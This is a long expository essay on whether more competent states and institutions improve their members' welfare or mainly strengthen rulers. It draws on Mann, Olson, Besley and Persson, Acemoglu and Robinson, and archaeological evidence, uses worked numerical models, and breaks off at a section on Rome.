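# Does greater institutional competence historically improve welfare or only power?

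## What competence, power and welfare mean here

Institutional competence is how well an organisation achieves the aims it acts on. By this definition, a secret police force that finds the people it is looking for is competent, as is a post office that delivers its letters. Historians, economists and political scientists have long asked whether organisations that grow more competent make life better for the people they govern, or mainly strengthen whoever runs them. Most of their research concerns states, which leave records over centuries and can do great good and damage. The question also arises for firms, churches and international bodies, and has lately interested people who hope to raise a whole society's competence with artificial intelligence.

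*The State of State Capacity* (Cingolani, 2013) traces research on the subject to Marxist writers of the 1960s, who asked how far a welfare state could act independently of the ruling class, and to scholars of the 1970s and 1980s such as Charles Tilly and Theda Skocpol, who studied war, taxation and revolution. Much of that work was about what makes a state strong, which is a separate question from whether its strength benefits the people it governs.

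Competence has to be defined separately from welfare, because if "competent government" means government whose citizens do well, competence improves welfare by definition. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, keeps the two separate by defining governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. The quality of governance depends on how well officials (the agents) carry out the wishes of the rulers or voters who direct them (the principals), so an authoritarian regime can be well governed. Fukuyama leaves democracy out of the definition because including it would make it impossible to test whether democracy produces good governance.

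The political scientist Bo Rothstein objected that a state with efficient concentration camp guards is not obviously better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Fukuyama replies that almost all governments want schools, health and public safety, so an extreme case should not decide the matter. He adds that anyone who starts judging a state's goals will find it hard to stop, and would have to decide, for example, whether the American army is a poor army because they disapprove of the invasion of Iraq. His reply works for measuring bureaucracies, but the guards are the most important case for whether competence helps people, because a prisoner is better off with the less competent guard, who takes bribes.

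An organisation's aims here are the ones it acts on, which may differ from those in its charter. The Effective Institutions Project, which works on improving decisions in powerful organisations, advises treating the preferences shown by an organisation's actions as its real goals when, for example, an agency puts its own hold on power ahead of results for the public. An institution's members are the people it governs or claims to serve, excluding those who direct it. Welfare means how well people's lives go, and researchers measure it through survival, health, height (which reflects childhood nutrition), consumption, safety and reported life satisfaction. One measure can improve while another worsens, as in Fukuyama's example of a police state that reduces street crime by mass arrest and torture.

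### State capacity and bureaucracy

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its policies. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it more precisely as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government wants from it. The more likely the policy makes that outcome, the greater the state's capacity. The outcome can be "almost anything, even something sinister".

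Nobody can observe a causal link directly, and many researchers infer capacity from results such as low violence. Lindvall and Teorell point out that explaining low violence by high capacity then becomes circular. They prefer to measure a state's resources, which are revenue, skilled staff and information. They multiply the three together, reasoning that a state that knows nothing about its population cannot spend its money well. Researchers often use fiscal capacity, the ability to raise taxes, as a proxy for overall capacity, though they still dispute how to measure capacity.

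States use information for many purposes. The anthropologist James Scott uses the word legibility for the extent to which a state can identify, count and locate its people and their property. Epistemic institutions, which produce or check knowledge, do much of this work. They include census offices, statistics agencies, universities and the press. Dincecco and Wang (2022) observe in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* that tax collection, conscription and the prevention of rebellion all depend on accurate information about population and territory. Capacity is fungible when people build it for one purpose and can use it for another. For example, a register of addresses can guide vaccinators or police.

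Competence in one area of government never transfers perfectly to another. Cingolani recounts a study by Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold of two American programmes of the 1930s. The Agricultural Adjustment Act had capable administrators and lasted, while the National Industrial Recovery Act soon collapsed in conflict and confusion. The same government ran both, which is a reason to be careful with phrases like "a competent state".

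The usual model of a competent administration is Weberian bureaucracy, named after the German sociologist Max Weber. Its officials are appointed on merit, draw fixed salaries, follow written rules and answer to a hierarchy. They do not own their offices or live off the fees. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber meant this as an ideal type, a standard for comparing real administrations. He was not describing the German civil service or recommending that anyone copy it. Fukuyama notes that an impersonal, merit-based bureaucracy can still be very poor at getting things done.

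Weber thought bureaucracy technically superior to every other form of organisation, in private firms as much as in government. Because officials serve an office and owe no personal loyalty to a lord, they will work for anyone who gains control of the bureaucracy. Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968) that an occupying army need only replace the top officials and the rest will carry on. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him went on running their departments as if nothing had happened. But the people at the top may not be fully in charge. Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, and he thought officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

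### Mann's two kinds of power

Most later writers rely on the distinction between despotic and infrastructural power that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen from *Alice in Wonderland*, who can shout "off with his head" and have her way, provided the victim is at hand. Historical emperors had great despotic power, but they found it hard to catch a subject who stayed out of sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill an opponent on a whim, yet the state can tax wages at source, store records on everyone and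 enforce its will within a day almost anywhere in its territory.

Mann combined the two dimensions into four types of state, each of which real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (Assyria, Persia, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

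The distinction clears up an ambiguity in the word "power". State capacity is nearly the same as infrastructural power, and Lindvall and Teorell build their definition on Mann's, as do Dincecco and Wang. A more competent state therefore has more infrastructural power almost by definition. We need evidence to tell whether its despotic power also grows and whether its members live better.

In Mann's reading of history, infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. Non-despotic states existed in early Mesopotamia, ancient Greece and medieval city republics. If competence alone produced despotism, despotic power should have grown over five thousand years of improving administration. Mann even suspected that despotism weakened the infrastructural power of the Nazi and Soviet regimes, since neither mobilised its society for the Second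 World War as fully as Britain did. But he also expected that as infrastructural power grows and binding rules multiply, despotic treatment of individuals, and perhaps of marginal minorities, becomes more likely. Democratic states, in his account, are weak towards dominant groups and strong towards everyone else, a difference that average welfare across all members of society can hide.

Constraints on rulers are whatever can stop or remove them, such as elections, courts, legislatures, a free press and organised citizens. Orderly administration is no substitute for these constraints. Fukuyama distinguishes rule *by* law, in which the executive governs through general and predictable rules, from rule *of* law, in which the rules also bind the executive. He classes nineteenth-century Prussia, Meiji Japan and contemporary China as having only rule by law.

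### A rough formula

In 2021 Lizka Vaintrob, then an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put the relation between aims and competence into a formula:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how closely an institution's aims match the general good, and it can be negative. Decision quality is how well the institution pursues those aims, whatever they are. The other factors include how much power it has. Because the terms multiply, better decisions increase the good an institution does if its value-alignment is positive, and the harm it does if its value-alignment is negative.

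Vaintrob therefore distinguished two ways of improving institutions. Value-neutral improvement raises the quality of decisions whatever the institution's aims, for example through a forecasting method that any organisation can adopt. Value-oriented improvement either improves an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. Vaintrob granted that value-neutral work might do good on balance, because institutions exist to benefit somebody and rarely set out to do harm. She remained unconvinced, since a few very harmful institutions could outweigh many mildly beneficial ones.

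In an invented example, five institutions start with equal power and a decision quality of 1, and their alignments range from +0.6 to −0.8.

| Institution | Alignment | Equal power | Equal power, quality doubled | E has triple power | E has triple power, quality doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
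| D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| E | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| **Sum** | | **+0.1** | **+0.2** | **−1.5** | **−3.0** |

With equal power, the total is slightly positive, and doubling everyone's competence doubles it. If E has three times the power of each of the others, the total is −1.5, and doubling everyone's competence lowers it to −3.0, even though three of the five institutions still have good aims. E needs only 1.125 times the power of each of the others to bring the total to zero. If E keeps its triple power but its alignment rises from −0.8 to −0.2, the total becomes +0.3, and doubling everyone's competence then raises it.

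The numbers in the example are made up, and nobody has a scale for measuring a real government's alignment. One figure per institution is also too few, because the same state can deliver mail to everybody and persecute some of them. A well-meaning organisation can also be so inept that it works against its own cause. Its decision quality is then below zero, and greater zeal makes things worse. The most important simplification is that the example keeps aims fixed while competence changes.

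### Three hypotheses

Whether aims do stay put is an empirical matter. Write *a* for alignment and *q* for decision quality, let *a* depend on *q*, and hold power fixed at 1. The benefit is then *a*(*q*) × *q*, and a small increase in competence changes it at the rate

*a* + *q* × (d*a*/d*q*).

The term *a* is the direct effect of doing the same things better. The other term is the effect of competence on institutions' aims, and three hypotheses differ on whether that effect is positive, zero or negative.

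**Improvement.** Here competence makes aims better, so d*a*/d*q* is positive. An institution that measures the results of its policies may drop the ones that hurt people, and new trained staff may bring professional norms with them. Fukuyama writes that almost all professional education teaches service to the public or the client; doctors, for example, learn to put the patient first. If the effect is strong enough, even an institution that begins with harmful aims does less harm as it becomes more capable.

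Under the **amplification** hypothesis, greater competence doesn't change an institution's aims, so d*a*/d*q* is zero and Vaintrob's formula holds unchanged. Weber's officials, who keep working for an occupier, fit this hypothesis best.

**Release.** Here competence makes leaders' aims worse, because leaders who can manage without other people's consent stop considering what those people want. Mann's imperial states could not penetrate society without the help of other powerful groups, and had to give those groups something in return. A modern state can assess and tax income "without our consent or that of our neighbours or kin", which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. *State Power and Staying Power* lists four ways a strong state apparatus keeps authoritarian regimes in office: it coerces rivals, extracts revenue, registers citizens and makes them dependent.

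An institution with an alignment of +0.4 and a quality of 1 gives its members a benefit of 0.4. If its quality doubles, the benefit under amplification rises to 0.8. If greater competence also raises alignment to +0.6, the benefit is 1.2. If it instead lets leaders drift to +0.1, the benefit falls to 0.2, and the reform leaves members worse off even though alignment is still positive. Members break even at +0.2, because halving the alignment cancels out the doubling of quality.

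If the improvement hypothesis is right, members should gain from a more capable state even where nothing restrains its rulers. If amplification is right, results should depend on who controls the state and what constrains them, with large gains in some places and disasters in others. If release is right, constraints should weaken after capacity grows. Each hypothesis could be right about different institutions, and a constraint that survives the growth in capacity may be why an institution shows amplification rather than release.

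### Why rich countries with capable states do not settle it

The most obvious evidence that competence improves welfare is that more capable states have richer citizens. Dincecco and Wang find this pattern in each comparison they make. For Western Europe from 1650 to 1913, they plot tax revenue against income per head. For the modern world, they do much the same with two other measures of capacity, the income tax's share of revenue and an index of censuses, registers and statistical agencies.

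The same pattern would appear if the causation ran the other way. Wealth may build the state, because rich societies have wages and trade that are easy to tax and literate people to staff the offices. Something else, such as a long peace or widespread schooling, may produce both wealth and a capable state. Weak states that lost wars may be missing from the data. Income per head is also an average, so it can rise while a minority suffers. Dincecco and Wang warn against reading their charts as proof of cause, though they also cite a growing body of research that finds capacity raises development.

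Ideally, a researcher would assign capable institutions at random, and history sometimes comes close to doing this. A natural experiment is a historical accident that exposes similar people to different institutions, so that a later difference in their lives probably comes from the institutions. For example, two empires might divide a province by treaty, with negotiators who know nothing about its villages. One empire sends salaried officials, while the other sells the right to collect taxes to the highest bidder. Neither the villagers' preferences nor the villages' wealth determined which empire ruled which village.

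A regression discontinuity narrows the comparison to villages just on either side of the treaty line, a few kilometres apart. Villages at opposite ends of the province may differ in soil, climate or language, but most such things should change gradually across that strip. If household consumption jumps at the line, the size of the jump is an estimate of the institutions' effect.

The method works only if nothing else changed at the border and the more enterprising families did not move across it. But many things tend to change together at a border. If one empire brought both salaried officials and elected councils, a researcher cannot tell from the villages alone which of the two caused the difference. The method also measures an effect for villages near one border, which may not hold in a capital city or another century.

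## Models of when capable rulers serve their subjects

In a formal model, one feature of a state can change while everything else stays fixed, which doesn't happen at a real border. A model shows what follows if rulers behave in a certain way, not whether they do. Most economists who have modelled this question assume that rulers are selfish, wanting income or to stay in office, and ask when their subjects gain anyway.

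### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson begins *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) with a monarchist in a poor Italian village, who argued that a king looks after his country as an owner looks after his house, fixing the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson uses the Chinese warlords of the 1920s to explain what is right in this argument. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army against bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

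A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. Villagers expect this and produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking only part of each harvest, because villagers who keep the rest will plant more and invest, which increases what he can take later. He also has a reason to forbid murder, which reduces the number of taxpayers, and to provide public goods such as order, roads and defence when they raise his tax revenue by more than they cost.

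Olson calls the ruler's stake in total output an encompassing interest. If he takes a third of all income in tax, he gets back a third of any income his public goods add. He therefore stops spending when the last dollar he spends raises national income by three dollars, although his subjects would gain from more spending. He also raises the tax rate until any further rise would shrink his revenue.

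For this reason Olson rejects the metaphor of the predatory state and compares the ruler to a rancher, who waters and guards his cattle. But a rancher looks after only profitable animals, and Olson's argument gives the ruler no reason to protect people who produce no taxable income, or a minority whose land is worth more to the ruler than their labour.

The argument also depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who expects to last only one year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and by printing money and repudiating debts. Even a secure autocrat cannot convincingly promise restraint, because no court in his country can overrule him. Olson concludes that subjects who said "long live the king" had good reason to mean it, and that autocracies will rarely perform well for more than a generation.

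In Olson's account, an elected majority taxes less than an autocrat, even if it is just as selfish, because its members also earn a living in the economy they tax. At the rate that maximises revenue, a slight tax cut leaves revenue unchanged and raises everyone's earnings, so the majority gains from the cut but an autocrat does not. Narrow groups are much worse, because a lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

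Olson also claimed that no large society ever obtained order by agreement, but some archaeological evidence suggests otherwise. *The Taxing Challenges of the State* (Muñoz-Sobrado, Piolatto and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of ancient southern Iraq by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring. When a river shifted away from a settlement, the land became useless without canals, so there was less for a bandit to take. Yet states were more likely to form there, and they dug canals and collected tribute. These early governments probably coordinated a number of extended households, and Olson did expect small groups to cooperate. The finding therefore weakens his account of how states began more than his account of how an established autocrat behaves.

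### A worked tax example

In the 1990s Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the argument into mathematics, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. The ruler chooses a tax rate *t* and an amount of public goods *G*. Output *Y* rises with public goods and falls with the tax rate, because taxes discourage work. The ruler maximises revenue minus spending on public goods:

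*t* × *Y*(*t*, *G*) − *G*

The ruler raises the tax rate *t* until the fall in output *Y* cancels his gain from taking a larger share (d*Y*/d*t* = −*Y*/*t*). He spends on public goods until the last dollar raises output by 1/*t* dollars. At a tax rate of one third, that is three dollars, as in Olson's rule.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when such a ruler becomes more competent. Potential output is 20√*G*, where *G* is the amount of public goods, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The share actually produced is 1 − *kt*, where *t* is the tax rate and *k* measures how much output the tax destroys or drives into hiding. Better tax administration, with accurate land registers and honest collectors, lowers *k*.

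With *k* = 1, the ruler collects *t*(1 − *t*) of potential output. This share peaks at one quarter, when the tax rate is 50%. He then chooses *G* to maximise 5√*G* − *G*, which gives *G* = 6.25. Potential output is then 50. Subjects produce half of it, 25, and keep 12.5. The ruler collects the other 12.5, spends 6.25 on public goods and keeps 6.25.

If *k* falls to 0.75, the ruler's best tax rate rises to 67%, and he collects a third of potential output. Public goods now earn him more, so he buys 11.1 units. Output rises to 33.3, but subjects keep only a third of it.

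| | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Subjects keep | Ruler nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*k* = 1) | 50% | 6.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Better tax collection (*k* = 0.75) | 67% | 11.1 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Tax capped at 40%, *k* = 1 | 40% | 5.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| Tax capped at 40%, *k* = 0.75 | 40% | 7.8 | 39.2 | 23.5 | 7.8 |
| Better public goods (24√*G*, *k* = 1, no cap) | 50% | 9.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 |
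| All tax spent on public goods, *k* = 1 | 25% | 14.1 | 56.3 | 42.2 | 0 |
| All tax spent on public goods, *k* = 0.75 | 30% | 21.4 | 71.9 | 50.5 | 0 |

In the model, better tax collection makes the country a third richer but its people 11% poorer. If a parliament or a firm custom keeps the tax rate at 40%, the same improvement raises subjects' income by 36%, because the ruler can gain only by making the economy larger. Better public goods, such as those built by more skilled engineers, help subjects even without a cap. The ruler's best tax rate stays the same, so he and his subjects both gain 44%. Whether competence helps subjects therefore depends on what the state becomes good at and on what limits the ruler.

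Whether greater competence helps subjects also depends on where the state starts. Without a cap, subjects' income in the example peaks at exactly *k* = 1. At *k* = 2 the tax office is so ineffective that the ruler taxes only 25%, provides few public goods and leaves subjects with 9.4, so improvement from there helps them. At *k* = 0.5 he taxes away everything. Muñoz-Sobrado and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2005 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Very weak rulers expect too little revenue to make public goods worth providing, very strong ones tax so heavily that private investment largely stops, and the economy does best somewhere between.

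The capped rows apply only if the cap survives. In the case the release hypothesis describes, the new registers and collectors also let the ruler ignore parliament, and the subjects' figure falls from 17.3 to 11.1 even though the state has become more efficient and the country richer.

Some rulers face no parliament but fear an uprising. In CORE Econ's *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, a textbook example, a dictator spends $5 million a year on public services and keeps the rest of the tax. He can expect ten years in office if he keeps nothing, and one year less for each extra $10.5 million he keeps a year. He keeps the most in total by collecting $57.5 million a year for an expected five years. Suppose he then acquires a secret police that halves the time in office he loses for each extra million. By the same arithmetic, he collects $110 million a year, still for five years,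 and his subjects gain nothing from this kind of competence because he provides the same services.

### Selfish rulers who act like good ones

A government does not have to be benevolent to serve its subjects. McGuire and Olson proved that if the ruling group earns a large enough share of the country's market income, it keeps no tax revenue for itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods, because taxing more than those goods require would cost its own members more than they gained. They call such a group a super-encompassing interest.

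With the numbers above and *k* = 1, the ruling group governs ideally if it earns at least a third of market income. When *k* falls to 0.75, it needs 42%. A group that earns 35% therefore governs ideally with the poor tax office but starts to enrich itself with the good one. Its own income rises from 14.8 to 18.2, while everyone else's falls from 27.4 to 23.5. Its motives haven't changed, but it can now tax other people with less loss of output.

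A public-spirited provincial government cannot make up for a selfish ruler above it. Azfar and McGuire model an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government, which may levy taxes and supply extra public goods. They find that a provincial government acting in its voters' interest will do neither. In their worked example with *k* = 1, one more unit of local tax costs residents two units, one in tax and one in lost earnings, while the public goods it buys return only one. The voters would prefer lower taxes, but the province cannot cut those the autocrat imposes.

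McGuire (2015) later found, however, that a greedy government can spend more on productive public goods than a less greedy one would, because its redistribution shrinks the tax base so much that it invests to recover some of the loss. High public investment is therefore weak evidence that a government cares about its people's interests.

### Who pays to build capacity

In the worked example, the ruler gets a better tax office for free. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models when a government would choose to pay for one. The society in the model has two groups, and the group in office knows that the other may inherit what it builds. The government can invest in tax collection (fiscal capacity) and in the courts and registers that enforce contracts (legal capacity). Investing in one usually makes the other more worthwhile. Good courts enlarge the economy that the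 government can tax, and a good tax office lets it collect more from that growth.

In this model even a selfish government gives both groups all the legal protection it can, since weaker protection would reduce the income it could tax. Besley and Persson mention an exception from an earlier version, in which a ruling group that profits from cheap labour may deny the other group legal protection to keep its wages low. Once fiscal capacity is high enough, that motive disappears, because the rulers do better by letting the others prosper and taxing them. In that case competence improves a selfish government's policy. But the legal protection in the model is only against other private people. Besley and Persson assume there is no seizure by the government itself, which may be what a capable autocrat's subjects fear most.

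In *Weak States and Steady States*, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2013) let the game continue indefinitely and find that countries settle into one of three types. A common-interest state spends its revenue on public goods. A redistributive state builds extra fiscal capacity and uses it for transfers, which favour the group in power. A weak state makes no transfers and provides few public goods.

Their draft, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2010), gives the conditions for each. For every dollar the incumbents hand to their own group, institutions oblige them to give the other group at least *σ* dollars, where *σ* runs from 0 to 1. Checks and balances or proportional elections raise it. The tax office wears out and needs upkeep, which absorbs a share *u* of revenue. Rearranged, the condition for a common-interest state is

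*σ* ≥ 1 − 2*u*.

Upkeep makes public money expensive, so even an ideal government stops adding public goods while another dollar spent on them would still bring more than a dollar of benefit. If the incumbents gain less than that benefit from a dollar of transfers, they spend everything on public goods.

When upkeep takes 25% of revenue, a *σ* of 0.5 is enough for a common-interest state. When it takes 10%, *σ* has to reach 0.8. A country with a *σ* of 0.6 is therefore a common-interest state while its tax office takes 25% of revenue to run, but not once that share falls to 10%. If the incumbents are also secure, taxes then rise to the highest rate technically possible. For each dollar per head left after public goods and upkeep, a member of the ruling group gets back $1.25 and a member of the excluded group 75 cents. The excluded group gets slightly more public goods than before but pays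 far more tax. As in McGuire and Olson's model, cheaper taxation raises the standard that institutions have to meet. Besley and colleagues note that private economic growth has the same effect.

If *σ* is too low and power changes hands often, the state ends up weak. Incumbents don't build a tax office because they expect the other group to use it against them. Both groups would be better off with more capacity and a ban on transfers, but neither can trust the other to respect the ban. The country returns to the same low level of capacity from any starting point, which implies that a modern tax system installed by foreign donors would decay. In this model, a greater need for defence leads to lasting state development only if institutions also become fairer, whereas Charles Tilly's followers credit war with building European states.

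Besley, Marshall and Persson (2023), in *Well-being and State Effectiveness*, place most common-interest states in western Europe and North America, and name Afghanistan as a weak state. They count Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and China among the redistributive states, which they now call special-interest states. China is an awkward case because its incomes have grown enormously under rulers who face few constraints. They answer that a ruling elite may pursue growth when growth suits it, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute.

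A country that built a strong tax system despite weak constraints on its rulers and frequent changes of power would be clearer evidence against the theory. Across countries, state capacity, peace and constraints on rulers tend to occur together. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, and *Pillars of Prosperity* (Besley, Persson and Dann, 2021) makes no attempt to identify causes.

The models also leave out how greater capacity might change the limits on rulers, which matters for the three hypotheses. The draft treats both the fairness of institutions and the turnover of power as fixed from outside, which Besley and colleagues identify as a gap to fill. In their model, greater capacity can change what a government finds worthwhile, but the government cannot use that capacity to weaken the courts or make itself harder to remove.

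### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson fill part of that gap in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They treat the strength of the state and the strength of society as growing or shrinking in response to each other. Society is strong when ordinary people can organise, complain, refuse and vote. The elites who run the state and the people they govern compete for control, and each side decides how much effort to put into becoming stronger.

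The state and society each gain most from added effort when they are about equally strong. If the state is far stronger, organising against it is hopeless, so people give up and the state becomes despotic. If society is far stronger, local chiefs, clans and customs block every attempt to build an administration. People without a capable state are not free either, because they live in what Acemoglu and Robinson call a "cage of norms". Dincecco and Wang explain that where custom alone has to prevent conflict, it can restrict personal freedom and often subordinates women.

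Between these two outcomes lies the corridor, in which neither side can afford to stop. Citizens let the state take on new tasks because they can control it, and the new tasks give them a reason to organise better. Acemoglu and Robinson name this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which the runners have to keep going to stay where they are. (Mann's Red Queen was a despot, so the same character stands for opposite things in the two theories.)

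The theory implies that the most capable states in the long run will be those with strong societies, because a despot who already dominates society has less reason to keep improving his administration. Mann's observation that Britain mobilised more fully for the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union fits this prediction well.

The same shock should also have different effects in different places. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of war helped to make Prussia despotic because its rulers were already stronger than society. In Switzerland, where local communities were strong and central government hardly existed, a similar threat moved the country into the corridor. Whether greater state capacity is good for members of society therefore depends on whether society can keep up. A slow increase gives people time to respond, while a sudden one may push the country out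 of the corridor before they can. Besley and Persson's models don't include this effect, because they hold institutions fixed however fast capacity grows.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can see where the corridor's edges are. If a democracy collapses, a defender can always say it was closer to the edge than it looked. A fair test would require measuring state and social strength beforehand and predicting which countries will stay balanced. If a despotic state kept becoming more capable for several generations without pressure from an organised society, that would count heavily against the claim that competition between state and society produces the strongest states.

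### Rulers who avoid building capacity

Imperial China fits none of these theories well. Olson thought autocrats tax as much as they can, and gave the Bourbons, the Habsburgs and the late Roman emperors as examples. The Qing emperors, who ruled from 1644 to 1912, faced no parliament and could confiscate a subject's property, yet they collected a much smaller share of their country's income than western European governments did. In Britain, where parliament controlled taxation, revenue rose from 16% to 20% of GDP between 1715 and 1759, and Besley and Persson cite an estimate of 36% for the war years from 1803 to 1812.

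The economic historians Debin Ma and Jared Rubin described a "paradox of power" in a 2019 paper. An emperor needs officials to collect his taxes. If he demands a lot of revenue, he has to let them press the peasants hard, and they will take more than he asked for and keep the difference. He could pay them well to stay honest, but a promise of high pay is worth little to an official who knows that the emperor may confiscate his wealth in the next crisis and that nobody can stop him.

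In Ma and Rubin's model, an absolute emperor cannot make a binding promise to leave his officials' income alone. Instead, he pays them low salaries, asks for little revenue and lets them collect unrecorded fees. This works only as long as he cannot see how much they take, so better accounts and inspections would destroy the bargain. An absolute ruler may therefore be better off with a poor administration. A ruler bound by law can have a good one because the law protects his officials' income.

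If Ma and Rubin are right, constraints should come before capacity, and reforms by unconstrained rulers should not last. The Qing emperor Yongzheng's reform in the 1720s is a partial test. He legalised the local surcharges and used them to pay officials large extra salaries "to nourish honesty". The reform worked for a time and eroded under his successor, much as the model implies. An absolute monarchy that paid its officials well and watched them closely for several generations would be strong evidence against the model. Britain's example is inconclusive, because Besley and Persson attribute the eighteenth-century rise in its taxes to the long dominance of one party, the Whigs, who could expect to control the state capacity they built.

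The bargain had mixed results for the peasants. Their official taxes were low, but they also paid fees that no rule limited, and the government had too little money to do much for them.

In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), the political scientist Yuhua Wang describes a sovereign's dilemma that centres on the emperor's fear of his own elite. Elites with close ties to each other across the whole country can agree to strengthen the central state, because they all benefit from it, but they can also use those ties to remove the ruler. A ruler who wants to survive therefore keeps them divided, and divided elites will not build a strong state.

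Wang traces this through the marriage and kinship ties of leading families. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), a national aristocracy intermarried and clustered in the capital. The state was strong, and elites often deposed emperors. Later, the leading families married locally and relied on their own lineages for protection. Dincecco and Wang describe how these local networks turned elites away from the central state and made them a powerful interest group against it. Emperors then stayed in power longer and governed a weaker state. Dincecco and Wang describe a similar strategy in the Ottoman Empire, where the sultan played elite groups off against each other.

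Wang's history contradicts the other models on secure rulers. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to stay will look after the country, and Besley and Persson argue that secure incumbents invest more in the state. In Wang's history, the secure emperors had weak states. Part of the disagreement may arise because Besley and Persson mean the security of a whole group in power, while Wang means that of a single emperor, who may fear his own group most. But Olson also meant the individual ruler, so his claim and Wang's cannot both hold generally.

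Several modern authoritarian regimes have combined a strong state with long rule, which makes them the hardest cases for the sovereign's dilemma. The dilemma may hold only while a ruler must govern through powerful families. A ruler with salaried officials, a population register and taxes withheld from wages needs those families much less, and can have a strong state and still be secure in power. Ordinary subjects benefit when local families can no longer block schools and roads, but they are worse protected from a tyrant, whom the families can no longer remove.

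## Living standards under states from antiquity to 1900

For most of the past, nobody recorded people's incomes or causes of death, so most evidence of how they lived comes from their skeletons. Long bones give a person's height, pitting in the skull can indicate anaemia, and fractures can show that a person was struck.

### Early states

In *Against the Grain* (2017), James Scott argued that the first states, in Mesopotamia, were bad for most of the people in them. These states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. Cereals grow in the open and ripen at a predictable time, so a tax collector knows when to come and how much to expect. Roots and tubers can stay in the ground until the collector has gone, and Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories* mentions that people escaping state authority in Southeast Asia preferred to grow them. Unlike Olson's settled bandit, who makes his villagers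 richer, Scott's rulers had to capture villagers first and stop them leaving. Scott judged that "much, if not most, of the population of the early states was unfree" (quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is Government a Protection Racket?*).

According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), Scott reports that people who depended on grain were smaller and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, that the women were more likely to be anaemic, and that crowding exposed everyone to disease. He also suggests that the "dark ages" that followed the collapse of early states may have improved people's lives. But farming began thousands of years before the first states, so the skeletal evidence reflects the harm of living on grain in crowded settlements. To isolate the state's effect, a researcher would have to compare farmers inside and outside a state in the same region and century.

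The usual case for early states is that they reduced violence. Dincecco and Wang cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that societies without states lost more than 500 people per 100,000 to violence each year, compared with an American homicide rate of about 10 in the 1970s and 1980s. Pinker's figure includes deaths in warfare, which the American one excludes, so the two aren't equivalent. The stateless societies in his average also differed greatly from each other.

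Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, follow one region through the rise of its states, using records of 3,539 skeletons from Turkey, Iraq, Iran and the Levant. They counted people with weapon wounds, or with skull injuries above the line of a hat brim, which blows are more likely to cause than accidents. They found 323 such people, or 9.1%.

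Injuries were fairly rare among early farmers and peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and weak "proto-states" appeared. They then declined until about 1550 BCE, while kingdoms acquired administrators, law codes and courts. Baten and colleagues still find this decline after accounting for drought, population and new weapons, but they do not claim that the states caused it.

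However, violence peaked in the proto-state period, so comparing later states with that period makes them look safer. In the same estimates, people in the Early Bronze Age kingdoms suffered somewhat more violence than the early farmers, who had no state. The Middle Bronze Age looks safer than either, but only 199 skeletons date from it and the estimate is imprecise. In Turkey, which supplied two thirds of all the skeletons, violence did not clearly fall from its peak into the Early Bronze Age. The evidence suggests that a partly formed state is dangerous and that a stronger one can reverse the rise in violence, but it doesn't establish that life in a Bronze Age kingdom was safer than life before states.

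Kings may also have redirected some of the violence at foreigners. Baten and colleagues suggest this for Mesopotamia because injuries cluster along the eastern borders where royal inscriptions record campaigns. About 6% of the Mesopotamian skeletons have injuries, against 19% of those from Iran, though the gap partly reflects when people died, since nearly all the Iranian skeletons come from the proto-state period or the Iron Age. If Baten and colleagues are right, the kingdoms protected their members at the expense of outsiders.

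Violence seems to have risen again after about 1550 BCE, a period that included a long drought, the burning of many cities and then the growth of the Assyrian empire, which deported whole populations. This rise is less certain than the earlier fall. Assyria could mobilise far more people than any earlier kingdom, but there is no sign in the skeletons that this made its subjects safer.

### Rome and after

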